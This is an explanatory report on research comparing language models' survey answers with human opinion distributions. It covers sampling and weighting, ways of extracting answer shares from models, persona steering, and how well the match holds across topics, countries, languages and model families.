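# How closely language models match human opinion distributions, and whether the match holds across topics and models

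## What is compared, and the three questions

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of human writing to produce text. Since about 2022, political scientists and computer scientists have been asking these models survey questions and comparing the answers with those of real respondents. Some want to know whose views the models' answers convey to their users. Others hope for a cheap supplement to polls, which have grown more expensive as fewer people agree to take part.

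In a survey item about housing, respondents ranked a list of options, and 33.7% put dedicated housing supply first or second. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), the language model GPT-6-sol answered the same item many times, each time in the role of a different person described to it, and 98.8% of these simulated people put dedicated housing supply in their top two. The *reference population* is the people whose survey answers the model is compared with, and the *match* is how close its answers come to theirs. Here the match is poor. Much of the literature calls the match "alignment", which AI researchers also use to mean whether a system does what its makers intend.

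In June 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 3,488 US adults about AI in healthcare. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, report that 60% were uncomfortable with AI for tasks like diagnoses and treatments and 30% were comfortable, leaving 10% who gave neither answer. The *opinion distribution* of US adults on this question is the share who gave each answer, or 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. A model's opinion distribution is the share of its answers that falls on each option. Suppose a model answered "uncomfortable" 95 times in 100, "comfortable" 4 times and neither once. Its most common answer would match the public's, but 35 of its 100 answers would have to change for its distribution to match. Statisticians call this fraction, 0.35, the total variation distance.

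Lopsided answers of this kind are common. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that simulated respondents tend to make some answers look nearly universal and exaggerate differences between demographic groups.

### Where the human shares come from

Pew's respondents belong to the American Trends Panel, a standing group of roughly 10,000 adults whose answers several studies also compare with those of language models. The panel uses *probability* sampling, which means that the pollster picks people at random, nearly every adult has a chance of selection, and nobody can volunteer. According to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel*, Pew now draws households at random from the Postal Service's list of residential addresses. The adult in each household with the next birthday takes a first survey, and Pew then invites them to join.

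Opt-in polls survey people who sign themselves up. Pew Research Center estimates that someone with five bot accounts could in theory earn $30,000 a month from such polls, compared with $22 from Pew's own panel. Human benchmarks built from opt-in polls may therefore already contain AI answers.

Random selection also lets pollsters calculate their likely error. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) gives a margin of error of plus or minus 1.6 percentage points for a survey of 5,119 panel members in February 2026. But the cumulative response rate was 3%, counting people who ignored the recruitment survey or later left the panel, and those people may think differently from the ones who stayed.

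*Survey weights* are the usual repair. A weight is a number that fixes how much one person's answer counts. Pew starts from each member's chance of selection and then adjusts the weights until the make-up of the sample agrees with known figures for the population. If a group makes up 10% of adults but 20% of the sample, because Pew recruited extra members of it, each of them counts for half a person and everyone else for slightly more than one. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, write the resulting distribution for a question q as

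D(q) = Σ w(h) · F(h, q)

where the sum runs over all respondents h, F(h, q) marks the option that person h chose, and the weights w(h) add up to one. Weights can correct only for traits that someone has measured, so the human side of the comparison remains an estimate. If a model lands within a point or two of the survey, the data cannot show whether it is slightly wrong about the population or exactly right.

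### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability, p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the words "Can you come", after which "home" is likely and "bananas" is not. After "Can you eat", "bananas" is more likely than "home". The model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

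When a language model is given a survey question with lettered options, it assigns each letter a probability of being the next token. It might give A a probability of 0.55 and B 0.45. A program that samples from these probabilities will choose A in about 55 of 100 runs, while one that always takes the most likely token will choose A every time. The opinion distribution therefore depends partly on the procedure, and researchers can get different results from the same model depending on whether they read off the letter probabilities, count repeated answers, or ask the model to write down percentages.

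A model's answers also depend on how it was trained. A *base model* has learned only to predict text, so it continues a survey question as a document containing that question might. *Instruction tuning* is further training, often on people's ratings of the model's replies, that makes a base model follow requests. The chatbots that most people know have gone through it. A base model can imitate many kinds of writer, whereas a tuned model tends to answer as one character, a helpful assistant. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) suggest that a tuned model asked to play a conservative answers as an assistant playing a conservative, and that this extra layer makes its answers less varied. They acknowledge that tuning may simply reduce variety without any such character being involved, and their data do not settle which explanation is right.

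### Default answers and predictions of a group

Researchers have two different aims, which the literature often mixes. One is to find out whose opinions a model's *default answers* resemble, meaning the answers it gives when it hasn't been told whom to speak for. The other is to find out whether a model can predict a particular group's answers. This requires *steering*, in which the researcher describes a person or group to the model or shows it examples of the group's answers.

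The work on prediction goes back to Argyle and colleagues. They used OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, and data from thousands of real participants in American surveys, including the national election studies of 2012, 2016 and 2020. For each participant, they wrote a short first-person backstory (ideology, party, race, sex and so on) and had the model continue the text. They called the result a *silicon sample*.

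Let V be a vote and B a voter's background. The share of a vote in the population is the sum, over all backgrounds, of P(V | B) × P(B). People who write on the internet are not a cross-section of the electorate, so the P(B) that a model has absorbed is wrong. Argyle and colleagues therefore took P(B) from a representative survey and used the model only for P(V | B). This works as long as the model's P(V | B) is right, which has to be tested. They call the wider property of mirroring the patterns of attitudes within human groups *algorithmic fidelity*.

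In one test by Argyle and colleagues, human judges read short lists of words describing Democrats or Republicans. The judges thought a person had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. This is good evidence that the lists read alike, but much weaker evidence that the model reproduces the share of people who hold each opinion, since it could write plausible Republicans and still produce too many who agree with one another. Argyle and colleagues thought that researchers on US politics could confidently use silicon samples to explore hypotheses before going to human subjects. Four years later, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reported that synthetic surveys estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

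Santurkar and colleagues made default answers a separate subject of study. They put 1,498 Pew questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and compared the answers with those of the US public and of 60 groups within it. They also tested steering, and called the match "representativeness" for default answers and "steerability" for steered ones.

The distinction matters because a model can succeed at one without succeeding at the other. By default, a model has a single distribution for each question, so it cannot match both Democrats and Republicans where they disagree. A model steered to answer as each group can. Conversely, a model could reproduce the public's split on medical AI exactly, but give that same split whether a researcher asks it to answer as a young nurse or as a retired farmer. Its answers would then not show how nurses and farmers differ.

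Real models show the difference. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a study of the European Social Survey in which a country label in the prompt raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, so that the simulated averages became a moderate guide to how countries differ instead of no guide at all. A correlation measures whether the countries that score high in the survey also score high in the simulation, and it can be high even when every simulated average is wrong. Santurkar and colleagues note that one OpenAI model expressed over 99% approval of Joe Biden in its default answers. In *Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-based Political Issue Polling*, Sanders, Ulinich and Schneier (2023) steered another OpenAI model from the same period with descriptions of ideology, age, race and gender. Its answers followed the differences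 between liberals and conservatives, with correlations typically above 0.85, but followed differences of age, race and gender much less well.

Grief-Albert and colleagues distinguish two kinds of prediction. In *emulation*, the model answers in the role of many individuals and the researcher counts the answers. In *estimation*, the model gives the group's percentages directly. Grief-Albert's team attributes much of the conflict between earlier studies to a failure to distinguish the two. One tuned model, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, had an average total variation distance from Pew's data of 0.185 when estimating and 0.427 when emulating. Assigning equal shares to every option would have given a distance of 0.271, so the model was more accurate than that baseline only when estimating.

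Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found the same thing in a task that didn't involve opinions. They told GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it wrote 70 and 30. A good forecast of a group is therefore no evidence that simulated members of the group will answer well.

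It is also unclear how accurate a forecast must be to count as good. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), human annotators who guessed other people's opinions were off by 0.250 on average, and GPT-4 was off by 0.204. But doing better than people is a weak test, because people guess the opinions of the opposing party badly.

### Three questions and one average

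Whatever a researcher's aim, the three questions are how close the match is, whether it holds across topics, and whether different *model families* (each a line of models from one developer) give similar answers.

An average score over all the survey questions measures only how close the match is overall. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match, one model might score 0.95 on economic questions and 0.65 on religious ones, while another does the reverse. Both average 0.80, but the second is a much better match for someone studying religion. An average score also doesn't show whether models agree with each other. If the public splits 50/50 on a question, a model that splits 70/30 and one that splits 30/70 are both at a distance of 0.2 from the public but 0.4 from each other.

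The model that Sanders and colleagues tested was uneven in this way. It predicted opinion well on abortion bans and approval of the Supreme Court, but it relied too heavily on the familiar ideological divide when predicting opinion on American involvement in the war in Ukraine. Its training data ended in September 2021, before Russia's 2022 invasion.

How much the match varies by topic can also depend on the model family. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) compares four model families on three survey outcomes, labelled General, Effects and Use, and reports the correlation between simulated and real averages across the 27 EU countries. From General to Use, the correlation falls from 0.702 to 0.653 for Claude, from 0.580 to 0.193 for Grok, and from 0.480 to 0.185 for GPT. The average of all twelve correlations, about 0.52, understates the match for Claude and overstates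 it for GPT.

An average score can mislead even when closeness is the only question. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) had OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct write percentages for the answers to World Values Survey questions without naming a country, then ranked 66 countries and regions by how well their answers matched. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen virtually no Mongolian text. Mongolian answers are spread almost evenly across the options, and models also tend to write fairly even percentages. The high score probably reflects this coincidence more than similar opinions, though Liu and colleagues do not rule out that the opinions are similar.

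### Whether a match is desirable

A pollster wants a simulated population to match the real one, including its ugly opinions. It is much less clear that an assistant that talks to the public should do the same. Santurkar and colleagues call their dataset, OpinionQA, "a probe rather than a benchmark" and warn against optimising for it indiscriminately. A model that matched the public perfectly would repeat the public's prejudices, and one that adapted to each user's group could deepen polarisation. Despite this warning, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists OpinionQA and its international counterpart, GlobalOpinionQA, as widely used benchmarks for matching distributions.

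*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes three ways a model can represent a divided public. The first, *distributional pluralism*, is to match the population's distribution of opinions. On Pew's question about medical AI, such a model would express discomfort to about 60 users in 100 and comfort to about 30. Under *steerable pluralism*, the model would faithfully adopt whatever perspective the user or the setting called for. Under *Overton pluralism*, named after the Overton window, the range of views a society treats as reasonable, it would present all the reasonable positions to every user. This last kind of answer looks the most useful for someone still making up their mind about AI in the clinic, but a model can't give it in response to a multiple-choice question.

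## Choosing the survey questions and the human population

Before questioning a model, a researcher has to choose a survey, which of its questions to use, and which people's answers to compare with the model's. These choices can change the score more than switching from one leading model to another.

### The main sources

Besides the American Trends Panel, three other sources are common. The Cooperative Election Study (CES) is a large survey of American adults that usually appears every two years. The World Values Survey (WVS) has questioned people around the world in seven waves since 1981 and repeats many questions from wave to wave. GlobalOpinionQA, introduced in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), combines 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys with 353 from the WVS.

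| Source | Countries | Respondents | Questions | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Trends Panel | United States | about 10,000 members; 5,119 in the February 2026 survey | 1,498 in OpinionQA | change from survey to survey |
| Cooperative Election Study | United States | about 60,000 in 2022 | 84 in the study by Gong and colleagues, described below | healthcare, fiscal policy, social equality, foreign relations |
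| World Values Survey, wave 7 | 66 countries and regions | over 1,000 per country | 290 | family, gender, poverty, trust, global governance |
| GlobalOpinionQA | those of its two source surveys | those of its two source surveys | 2,556 | politics, media, technology, religion, ethnicity |

The CES suits comparisons between groups of Americans. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) divided CES respondents into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race, averaging about 3,000 people each. The WVS suits comparisons between countries because it uses the same questionnaire in every country.

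GlobalOpinionQA has far more questions, but each country is scored only on the questions its people answered, so two countries' scores may be based on different questions. The source surveys had no topic labels, so Durmus and colleagues used a language model to sort the questions into 17 topics. Most questions fell under "Politics and policy" or "Regions and countries", so an average over the whole collection mainly measures the match on those two topics.

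### Which questions to keep

Many survey questions don't ask for an opinion. Gong and colleagues removed CES questions about factual knowledge, such as who is running for an office, and about personal experience. They also removed questions about political leaning, because their prompts already gave each group's ideology and the model could have answered by repeating it.

Knowledge questions cause a particular problem because models' answers show more knowledge than real respondents have. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to simulate 1,271 real participants in a survey of Baltimore and the surrounding county. Only 4% of the simulated residents knew nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, compared with 56% of real residents.

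Researchers must also decide how to treat people who give no opinion. GlobalOpinionQA often lists "Don't know" as an option, while Bafna and colleagues left out people who declined to answer. On Pew's question about medical AI, the public split 60 to 30, and 10% gave neither answer. Leaving out that 10% would change the split to 67 to 33, and a model that wrote 60, 30 and 10 would no longer match it exactly.

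### Sampling error

The likely error of a survey share depends on how many people answered. If a share p of the population holds an opinion and n people chosen at random answer, the *standard error* of the survey's share is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is the typical gap between the sample and the population. For an opinion that half the population holds, it is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points, with 100 respondents, and 1.1 points with 2,000. About 95% of samples land within two standard errors of the population figure, so a survey of 100 people could easily report anything from 40% to 60%.

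This error also affects the model's score. A model that gave the true population share on a yes-or-no question would still appear to be wrong by about 4 points on average when compared with a sample of 100 people, because the average gap between the sample share and the population share is about 0.8 standard errors.

Weighting survey responses increases the margin of error. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), 5,119 of the 5,854 panel members sampled in February 2026 responded. The formula for a simple random sample gives a 95% margin of 1.4 points for that many people, but Pew's published margin is 1.6 because a weighted sample carries less information than an unweighted sample of the same size.

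Comparing groups requires even more people, because both groups contribute error. The standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. The 2026 Baltimore survey included 563 people in full-time work and only 51 who were unemployed. On an evenly split question, their standard errors are 2.1 and 7.0 points, which combine to 7.3, so a gap must exceed about 14 points to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

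The same survey had 211 conservatives and 412 liberals, enough to detect a gap of about 8 points. But the average gap was 0.15 standard deviations, or about 7.5 points on an evenly split yes-or-no question, so the survey was too small to reliably rank the questions by how much they divided the two groups. GPT-4.1 failed to predict this ranking, but much of it was noise.

Gong and colleagues used broad groups for this reason, with only two categories for race, white and non-white. They acknowledge that such groups cannot capture differences among the people within them.

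A researcher on a budget can at least avoid making the problem worse by calculating the human shares from the full survey datasets, even when simulating few respondents. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) did this with the WVS and the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, simulating only about 100 respondents per question.

### What two halves of a sample reveal

Comparing the human sample with itself shows how well any prediction could do. Bafna and colleagues randomly split the 2026 Baltimore respondents in half 1,000 times and checked how well one half predicted the other. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the questions in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

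| What the ranking orders | One human half against the other | GPT-4.1 against one half |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Spread of answers | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| City–county difference | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Black–white difference | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Employed–unemployed difference | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Conservative–liberal difference | 0.35 | 0.03 |

Compared with the human column, the model did better on employment than on average answers, even though its score was lower (0.51 against 0.71). It did nearly as well on employment as 580 real people could, but fell far short of them on average answers.

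A perfect prediction could exceed the human figure, which Bafna and colleagues treat as an upper limit. Both halves of the human data contain sampling noise, which a perfect prediction would not. If two equally noisy halves correlate at 0.55, a perfect prediction would correlate with either of them at roughly √0.55, or 0.74. Predicting one half as well as the other half does is a realistic target, but it leaves room for improvement.

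Each half of a survey sample is also noisier than the full sample. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) corrects for this with the Spearman-Brown formula, which turns a correlation r between two halves into 2r/(1 + r) for the full sample. The resulting ceiling for comparisons across societies averaged 0.90. Its square is 0.81, so about a fifth of the variation between societies in that survey was noise.

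A similar correction applies to distances. If 400 people split evenly on a question, the standard error is 2.5 points for the full sample, 3.5 for each random half, and 5.0 for the difference between the halves, which is twice that of the full sample. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) found that real survey groups followed this ratio to within 2%, although it could check only groups of at least 40. So if a model is as far from the full sample as the halves are from each other, the gap is larger than sampling error alone would normally produce.

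### Published results and changing opinions

A language model may match a survey's results because it memorised them, since pollsters publish results online and developers train models on text from the internet. It may instead have inferred them from what it learned about the population, and its score would be the same either way. The 2022 CES appeared in March 2023, before the October 2023 training cutoff of GPT-4o-mini, the OpenAI model that Gong and colleagues tested. They think its training data probably didn't include results for their 20 groups, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed what the data contain.

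The surest way to rule out memorized answers is to have the model predict answers that don't exist yet. Bafna and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 each participant's demographic profile and 2025 survey answers, then had it answer 22 questions planned for 2026. They registered the predictions publicly on July 8, 2026, before the survey began. The rank correlation between predicted and actual average answers was 0.71. Ten of the questions had appeared in the 2024 survey, but without them the correlation rose to 0.80, so memory of older results doesn't explain the success.

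A coding error had discarded some valid simulated answers, and the predictions as registered, before the error was corrected, gave 0.62. The correction used the stored answers and no 2026 data, so it does not reopen the possibility of memorisation.

Although the ranking was good, the simulated and human distributions differed significantly on 20 of the 22 questions. For instance, 85% of simulated residents walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of real ones.

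Leaked answers can make a match misleading. Six other questions repeated ones from 2025, and the prompts contained each participant's earlier answers. Every simulated participant with a valid earlier answer gave it again, and all six distributions passed the statistical test that most of the new questions failed.

Unpublished results offer similar protection if they stay out of the training data. When a question is new, however, opinion may have changed since the model's training data ended. With an older survey, the model may have learned more recent views than the respondents held.

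Public opinion can change very little in a year. Bafna and colleagues found that 44 questions asked in both 2025 and 2026 kept almost the same order when ranked by average answer, with a rank correlation of 0.98. These questions were mostly about stable local matters, though, and a war or an election could change opinion much faster. The model that Sanders and colleagues tested in 2023 did poorly on questions about Ukraine for this reason.

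Over longer periods, the date of the survey makes a visible difference. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with three waves of the WVS on 75 shared questions. Both models matched the 2017–2022 wave better than the 2005–2009 and 2010–2014 waves. The comparison covers only countries whose answers the models matched about as closely as the average of all countries did, so the trend may differ elsewhere.

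### How the result changes with the country

In 2023, Durmus and colleagues asked one Anthropic model the questions in GlobalOpinionQA. Its default answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of about 1%, but 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. The model's error was about twice as large for Russians as for Americans.

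Naming a country moved the model's answers towards those of people in that country, sometimes too far. About 31% of Russians called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model gave this answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when asked how someone from Russia would respond.

Liu and colleagues extended the comparison to 66 countries and regions, using 144 opinion questions from the latest WVS wave. They had eight models write a percentage for each answer option: Aya-23, Llama 3, Qwen2.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. They measured the match with the *alignment score* of Santurkar and colleagues, which runs from 0 to 1 (a perfect match) and penalises an error less when the answers fall on neighbouring options.

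GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862, and most other models scored nearly as high. Scores varied much more between countries than between models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile, but 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.786 for Egypt. Its score for China was among its six lowest, even though the model is Chinese. Mongolia ranked near the top, which probably reflects evenly spread answers more than shared opinions.

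Liu and colleagues also averaged the human distributions of all the countries and scored how well that average matched each country. For most countries, the average matched better than DeepSeek-R1 did. This was true even for Chile, where the model had its second-highest score. Chileans' answers are close to the average, so a model can score well there without any particular knowledge of Chile.

A regional study complicates the picture. Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, took human answers from three Pew surveys covering 12 countries and territories in Asia, including India, Japan, Indonesia and Sri Lanka. They read off the probabilities that GPT-4o-Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Llama 3.2, Mistral and Gemma 3 gave to each option, and sorted the questions into topics by keyword. For the two commercial models, they report these alignment scores as percentages:

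| Topic | GPT-4o-Mini | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Government and politics | 95.2 | 94.6 |
| Other non-religious questions | 92.8 | 89.5 |
| Religion | 90.2 | 89.9 |
| Demographics | 88.8 | 90.8 |

Shankar and colleagues conclude that the models represent religious opinion worst, but by their own scores GPT-4o-Mini did worse on demographic questions and Gemini did slightly worse on the "other" group. The 95.2% and 94.6% they report for all non-religious questions are the scores for politics alone, so the headline gap of about five points seems to compare religion with the models' best topic. By another of their measures, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, GPT-4o-Mini matched human opinion almost equally well on religious and other questions, and Gemini matched it slightly better on religion.

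These scores for Asian publics are higher than those Liu and colleagues report for most of the world, but the two sets are not comparable because the questions, the models and the way of obtaining answers all differ.

### The language of the question

Respondents in Germany answer in German, so testing a model in English departs from how the survey was conducted. The WVS translates its questionnaire into every language that is the first language of at least 15% of a country's people. The public files for the three Asian surveys contain only English wording, so Shankar and colleagues paid translators $125 in total for versions in languages such as Hindi, Thai and Sinhala.

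Evidence is mixed on whether translating the questions improves the match. Durmus and colleagues used their model to translate questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish. Its answers in Russian were still closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians.

Liu and colleagues got a more favourable result with the official WVS translations. They tested eight languages in ten countries, each of which the WVS had surveyed in a single language. Switching from English to the local language raised the score in over 82% of 240 comparisons. The gains were modest, with the average default score across the eight models rising from 0.841 to 0.861 for Germany and from 0.812 to 0.837 for China.

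The two findings can both be true, because a model's answers can move closer to one country's opinions and still be closer to another's. The studies also differ in their models, translations and ways of obtaining answers, and neither isolates the cause. In *Mind the Gap*, the size of the improvement also depended on the measure. When Gemma 3 answered questions for Sri Lanka in Sinhala instead of English, the Jensen-Shannon divergence fell from 0.47 to 0.32, but the Hellinger distance fell only from 0.49 to 0.47.

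Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, examined whether models hold separate opinions in each language. They asked 15 models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting advice applications, which help voters find a party that shares their views. The statements were in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Only six models answered consistently enough across different wordings to be worth analysing. Their overall political leaning in the other four languages did not differ significantly from that in English, although their answers in German, Spanish and Italian favoured environmental protection more.

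Similar answers across languages could be a coincidence, so Weeber and colleagues trained two of the models, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1, towards left-wing or right-wing positions using only English party manifestos. The models' opinions shifted in all five languages, which is strong evidence that much of what produces a model's political answers is shared across those languages. Both models are fairly small, though, and the languages are Western ones with plenty of training text, so the result may not extend to larger models or to languages such as Sinhala or Thai.

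Even a perfect translation wouldn't specify which population a model should represent. The WVS covers 12 Spanish-speaking countries, and a question in Spanish doesn't indicate whether the model should answer as a Chilean or an Argentine.

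## Getting a distribution of answers out of a model

A survey measures the share of people who choose each answer by counting responses. A language model has no population to count, so researchers commonly get shares from it in one of three ways. They read the probabilities it assigns to the option letters, have it answer as each of many described people and count the answers, or ask it to write down the percentages.

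The sample prompts below all use a question modelled on Pew's item about medical AI.

### Log-probability distributions

> Question: How do you feel about doctors using AI for diagnoses and treatments? A. Uncomfortable. B. Comfortable. C. Neither. Answer:

The researcher doesn't need the model to write anything. The next token should be a letter, and the software reads off the probability of each one. Some probability always goes to other tokens, such as "I" or "The", so the researcher divides each letter's probability by the total for all the letters:

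D(A) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B) + p(C))

If the three probabilities are 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09, they total 0.90, and dividing each by that total gives shares of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. These shares are called the *log-probability distribution* because software usually reports the logarithms of the probabilities. Santurkar et al. and Durmus et al. both used it.

Rescaling can hide how rarely a model would answer with an option letter. Probabilities of 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001 also rescale to 60%, 30% and 10%, even though the model would begin with something else 99% of the time. A careful study therefore reports the total probability of the option letters before rescaling.

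The method works on any model whose token probabilities are visible, including every model with downloadable weights. Among commercial services, OpenAI's shows probabilities for only the most likely tokens, and Anthropic's showed none when researchers compared the methods in 2024. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, could see only five tokens from GPT-4. For most questions, none of the five was an option letter until they told the model to reply with a single letter. When a letter was still missing, they gave it the smallest visible probability or the leftover probability, whichever was lower.

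Base models can also be prompted this way, but their answers are sensitive to the prompt's phrasing. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, cite a study by Labat and colleagues in which the answers varied so much that surveys could not measure the models' political bias.

A log-probability distribution describes how often the model would choose each option if it had to reply with one letter. It doesn't directly measure how many people hold a view, and it may not describe what the model would say in a longer reply. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the most probable first token often doesn't match the answer a model goes on to write, which may start with words like "My answer is".

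### Persona sampling

> You are a 34-year-old nurse from Ohio and a moderate Democrat. How do you feel about doctors using AI for diagnoses and treatments? A. Uncomfortable. B. Comfortable. C. Neither. Reply with one letter.

The researcher asks the model the same question many times, with either different personas or the same one, and counts the answers. If 72 of 100 simulated people choose A, then A's share is 0.72. This share has the same sampling error as one from a survey of 100 people, up to 5 percentage points, and more calls to the model reduce the error.

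Persona sampling doesn't need access to probabilities, so it works on any model that follows the instruction, but base models often don't. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reports far more invalid answers from base models than from instruction-tuned ones, because they often ignored the answer format or listed several options. Argyle and colleagues avoided some of these problems by writing the persona as first-person text for GPT-3 to continue.

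The answers can vary because the personas differ and because the model picks tokens at random. The *temperature* setting controls how random the picks are by sharpening or flattening the token probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while at 0 the model always picks the most likely token. A study that repeats one persona at temperature 0 will therefore get the same answer nearly every time, even if people in the real group disagree.

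The resulting shares come from a silicon sample, whose quality depends on both its personas and the model's answers for each of them.

### Verbalized distributions

> What percentage of US adults would choose each answer to this question? How do you feel about doctors using AI for diagnoses and treatments? A. Uncomfortable. B. Comfortable. C. Neither. Give three numbers that add up to 100.

If the model writes 55, 35 and 10 as the percentages for three answers, the *verbalized distribution* is 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. The only calculation is dividing each number by the total, in case they don't add up to 100. The method needs only one call and works through any chat interface.

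Small or old models often fail to produce usable percentages. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Nicole Meister, Carlos Guestrin and Tatsunori Hashimoto got usable percentages from Llama 2 70B in 97% of attempts, but from Llama 3 8B in 40% and from a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model in 2%.

A verbalized distribution is a forecast of how a group would answer. If the prompt names no group, it is unclear whose answers the model is forecasting. For example, *Speak vs. Know* used an unsteered prompt that told models to rely on their understanding of how humans may respond. The resulting percentages were not default answers as this report uses the term, because the prompt did not ask the models for their own answers.

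### Describing a group and simulating it

Meister and colleagues compared the methods on three sets of questions. The first has 100 contentious questions from OpinionQA, with answers from Democrats, Republicans, men, women, and Black and white Americans. The second has 100 questions from GlobalOpinionQA on which countries disagreed most. They built the third themselves by asking 346 people how likely they were to read books from a selection of 235.

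For each question, they tried three kinds of prompt. One named no group. *Persona steering* told the model to answer as a group, such as Democrats. *Few-shot steering* added five similar questions with the group's real percentages. To keep the model from copying those percentages, they started with the ten most similar questions and kept the five whose distributions differed most.

Besides letter probabilities and written percentages, they tested a hybrid, in which the model writes a string of 30 letters meant to resemble 30 people's answers. The table gives the total variation distance from the human answers, averaged over all three datasets and both kinds of steering. Lower is better.

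| Model | Written percentages | String of 30 letters | Letter probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not available |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not available |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Every model did best with percentages. The letter probabilities put nearly all the weight on one or two options, and all of them did worse than giving every option an equal share, which would have scored 0.363.

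Ignorance of the group can't be the whole explanation, because the same thing happened with a coin. Meister and colleagues told GPT-4 the exact chance of heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities it assigned to "H" and "T" were far from the stated chance, while the percentages it wrote and a string of 30 flips came much closer. The *knowledge-to-simulation gap* is their term for the percentage by which the error grows when a model writes a string of answers instead of percentages. It ranged from 9% for GPT-3.5 to 44% for Claude Opus.

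Part of that gap comes from the length of the string. Even thirty random draws from the true human shares would miss those shares by 0.115 on average. This sampling error could account for most of the small gap for GPT-3.5, but not for the large one for Claude Opus.

Raising the temperature flattens the letter probabilities, which cut GPT-4's error from 0.550 to 0.273. For Llama 3 70B, the error fell only from 0.495 to 0.469. Both reductions are best cases, because Meister and colleagues chose the temperature that brought the probabilities closest to the human answers, which a researcher without those answers couldn't do.

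Steering had very different effects on political questions and on books, as the distances for written percentages show:

| | No steering | Persona | Few-shot | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, OpinionQA | 0.400 | 0.181 | 0.179 | 0.381 |
| Claude Opus, OpinionQA | 0.452 | 0.238 | 0.146 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4, books | 0.230 | 0.248 | 0.208 | 0.223 |
| Claude Opus, books | 0.210 | 0.285 | 0.207 | 0.223 |

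Naming the group roughly halved the error on OpinionQA. It increased the error on books, because the models stereotyped Democrats as readers. Across the five models, simulated Democrats had a 13% chance of saying they were "very unlikely" to read a given book, whereas 33% of real Democrats gave that answer. Giving the models real percentages for similar books largely removed the exaggeration.

Even then, the models barely did better than a guess of equal shares. But only about 18 people from each group rated each book, so even a perfect forecast of the wider group would have been off by about 0.15. The models' errors of about 0.21 are therefore not as bad as they look.

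Meister and colleagues also gave the OpinionQA and book questions to online crowd workers, who saw the same three kinds of prompt and wrote down percentages. Each question received four human estimates. GPT-4 guessed slightly better than the workers did. Workers guessing about their own group, such as Democrats judging Democrats or men judging men, were not significantly more accurate than outsiders.

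### Too little spread among simulated people

The comparison by Gong and colleagues is larger but covers a single model, GPT-4o-mini. It pairs 84 policy questions with 20 groups of Americans, for a total of 1,680 cases. For persona sampling, the researchers asked the model for the opinion of one person picked at random from a group, such as liberal white women. The answer had to be a one-sentence justification followed by a score. They sent each prompt 20 times, for 33,600 calls in all. For the direct method, they made one call per case and asked for the percentage of the group at each point of the scale.

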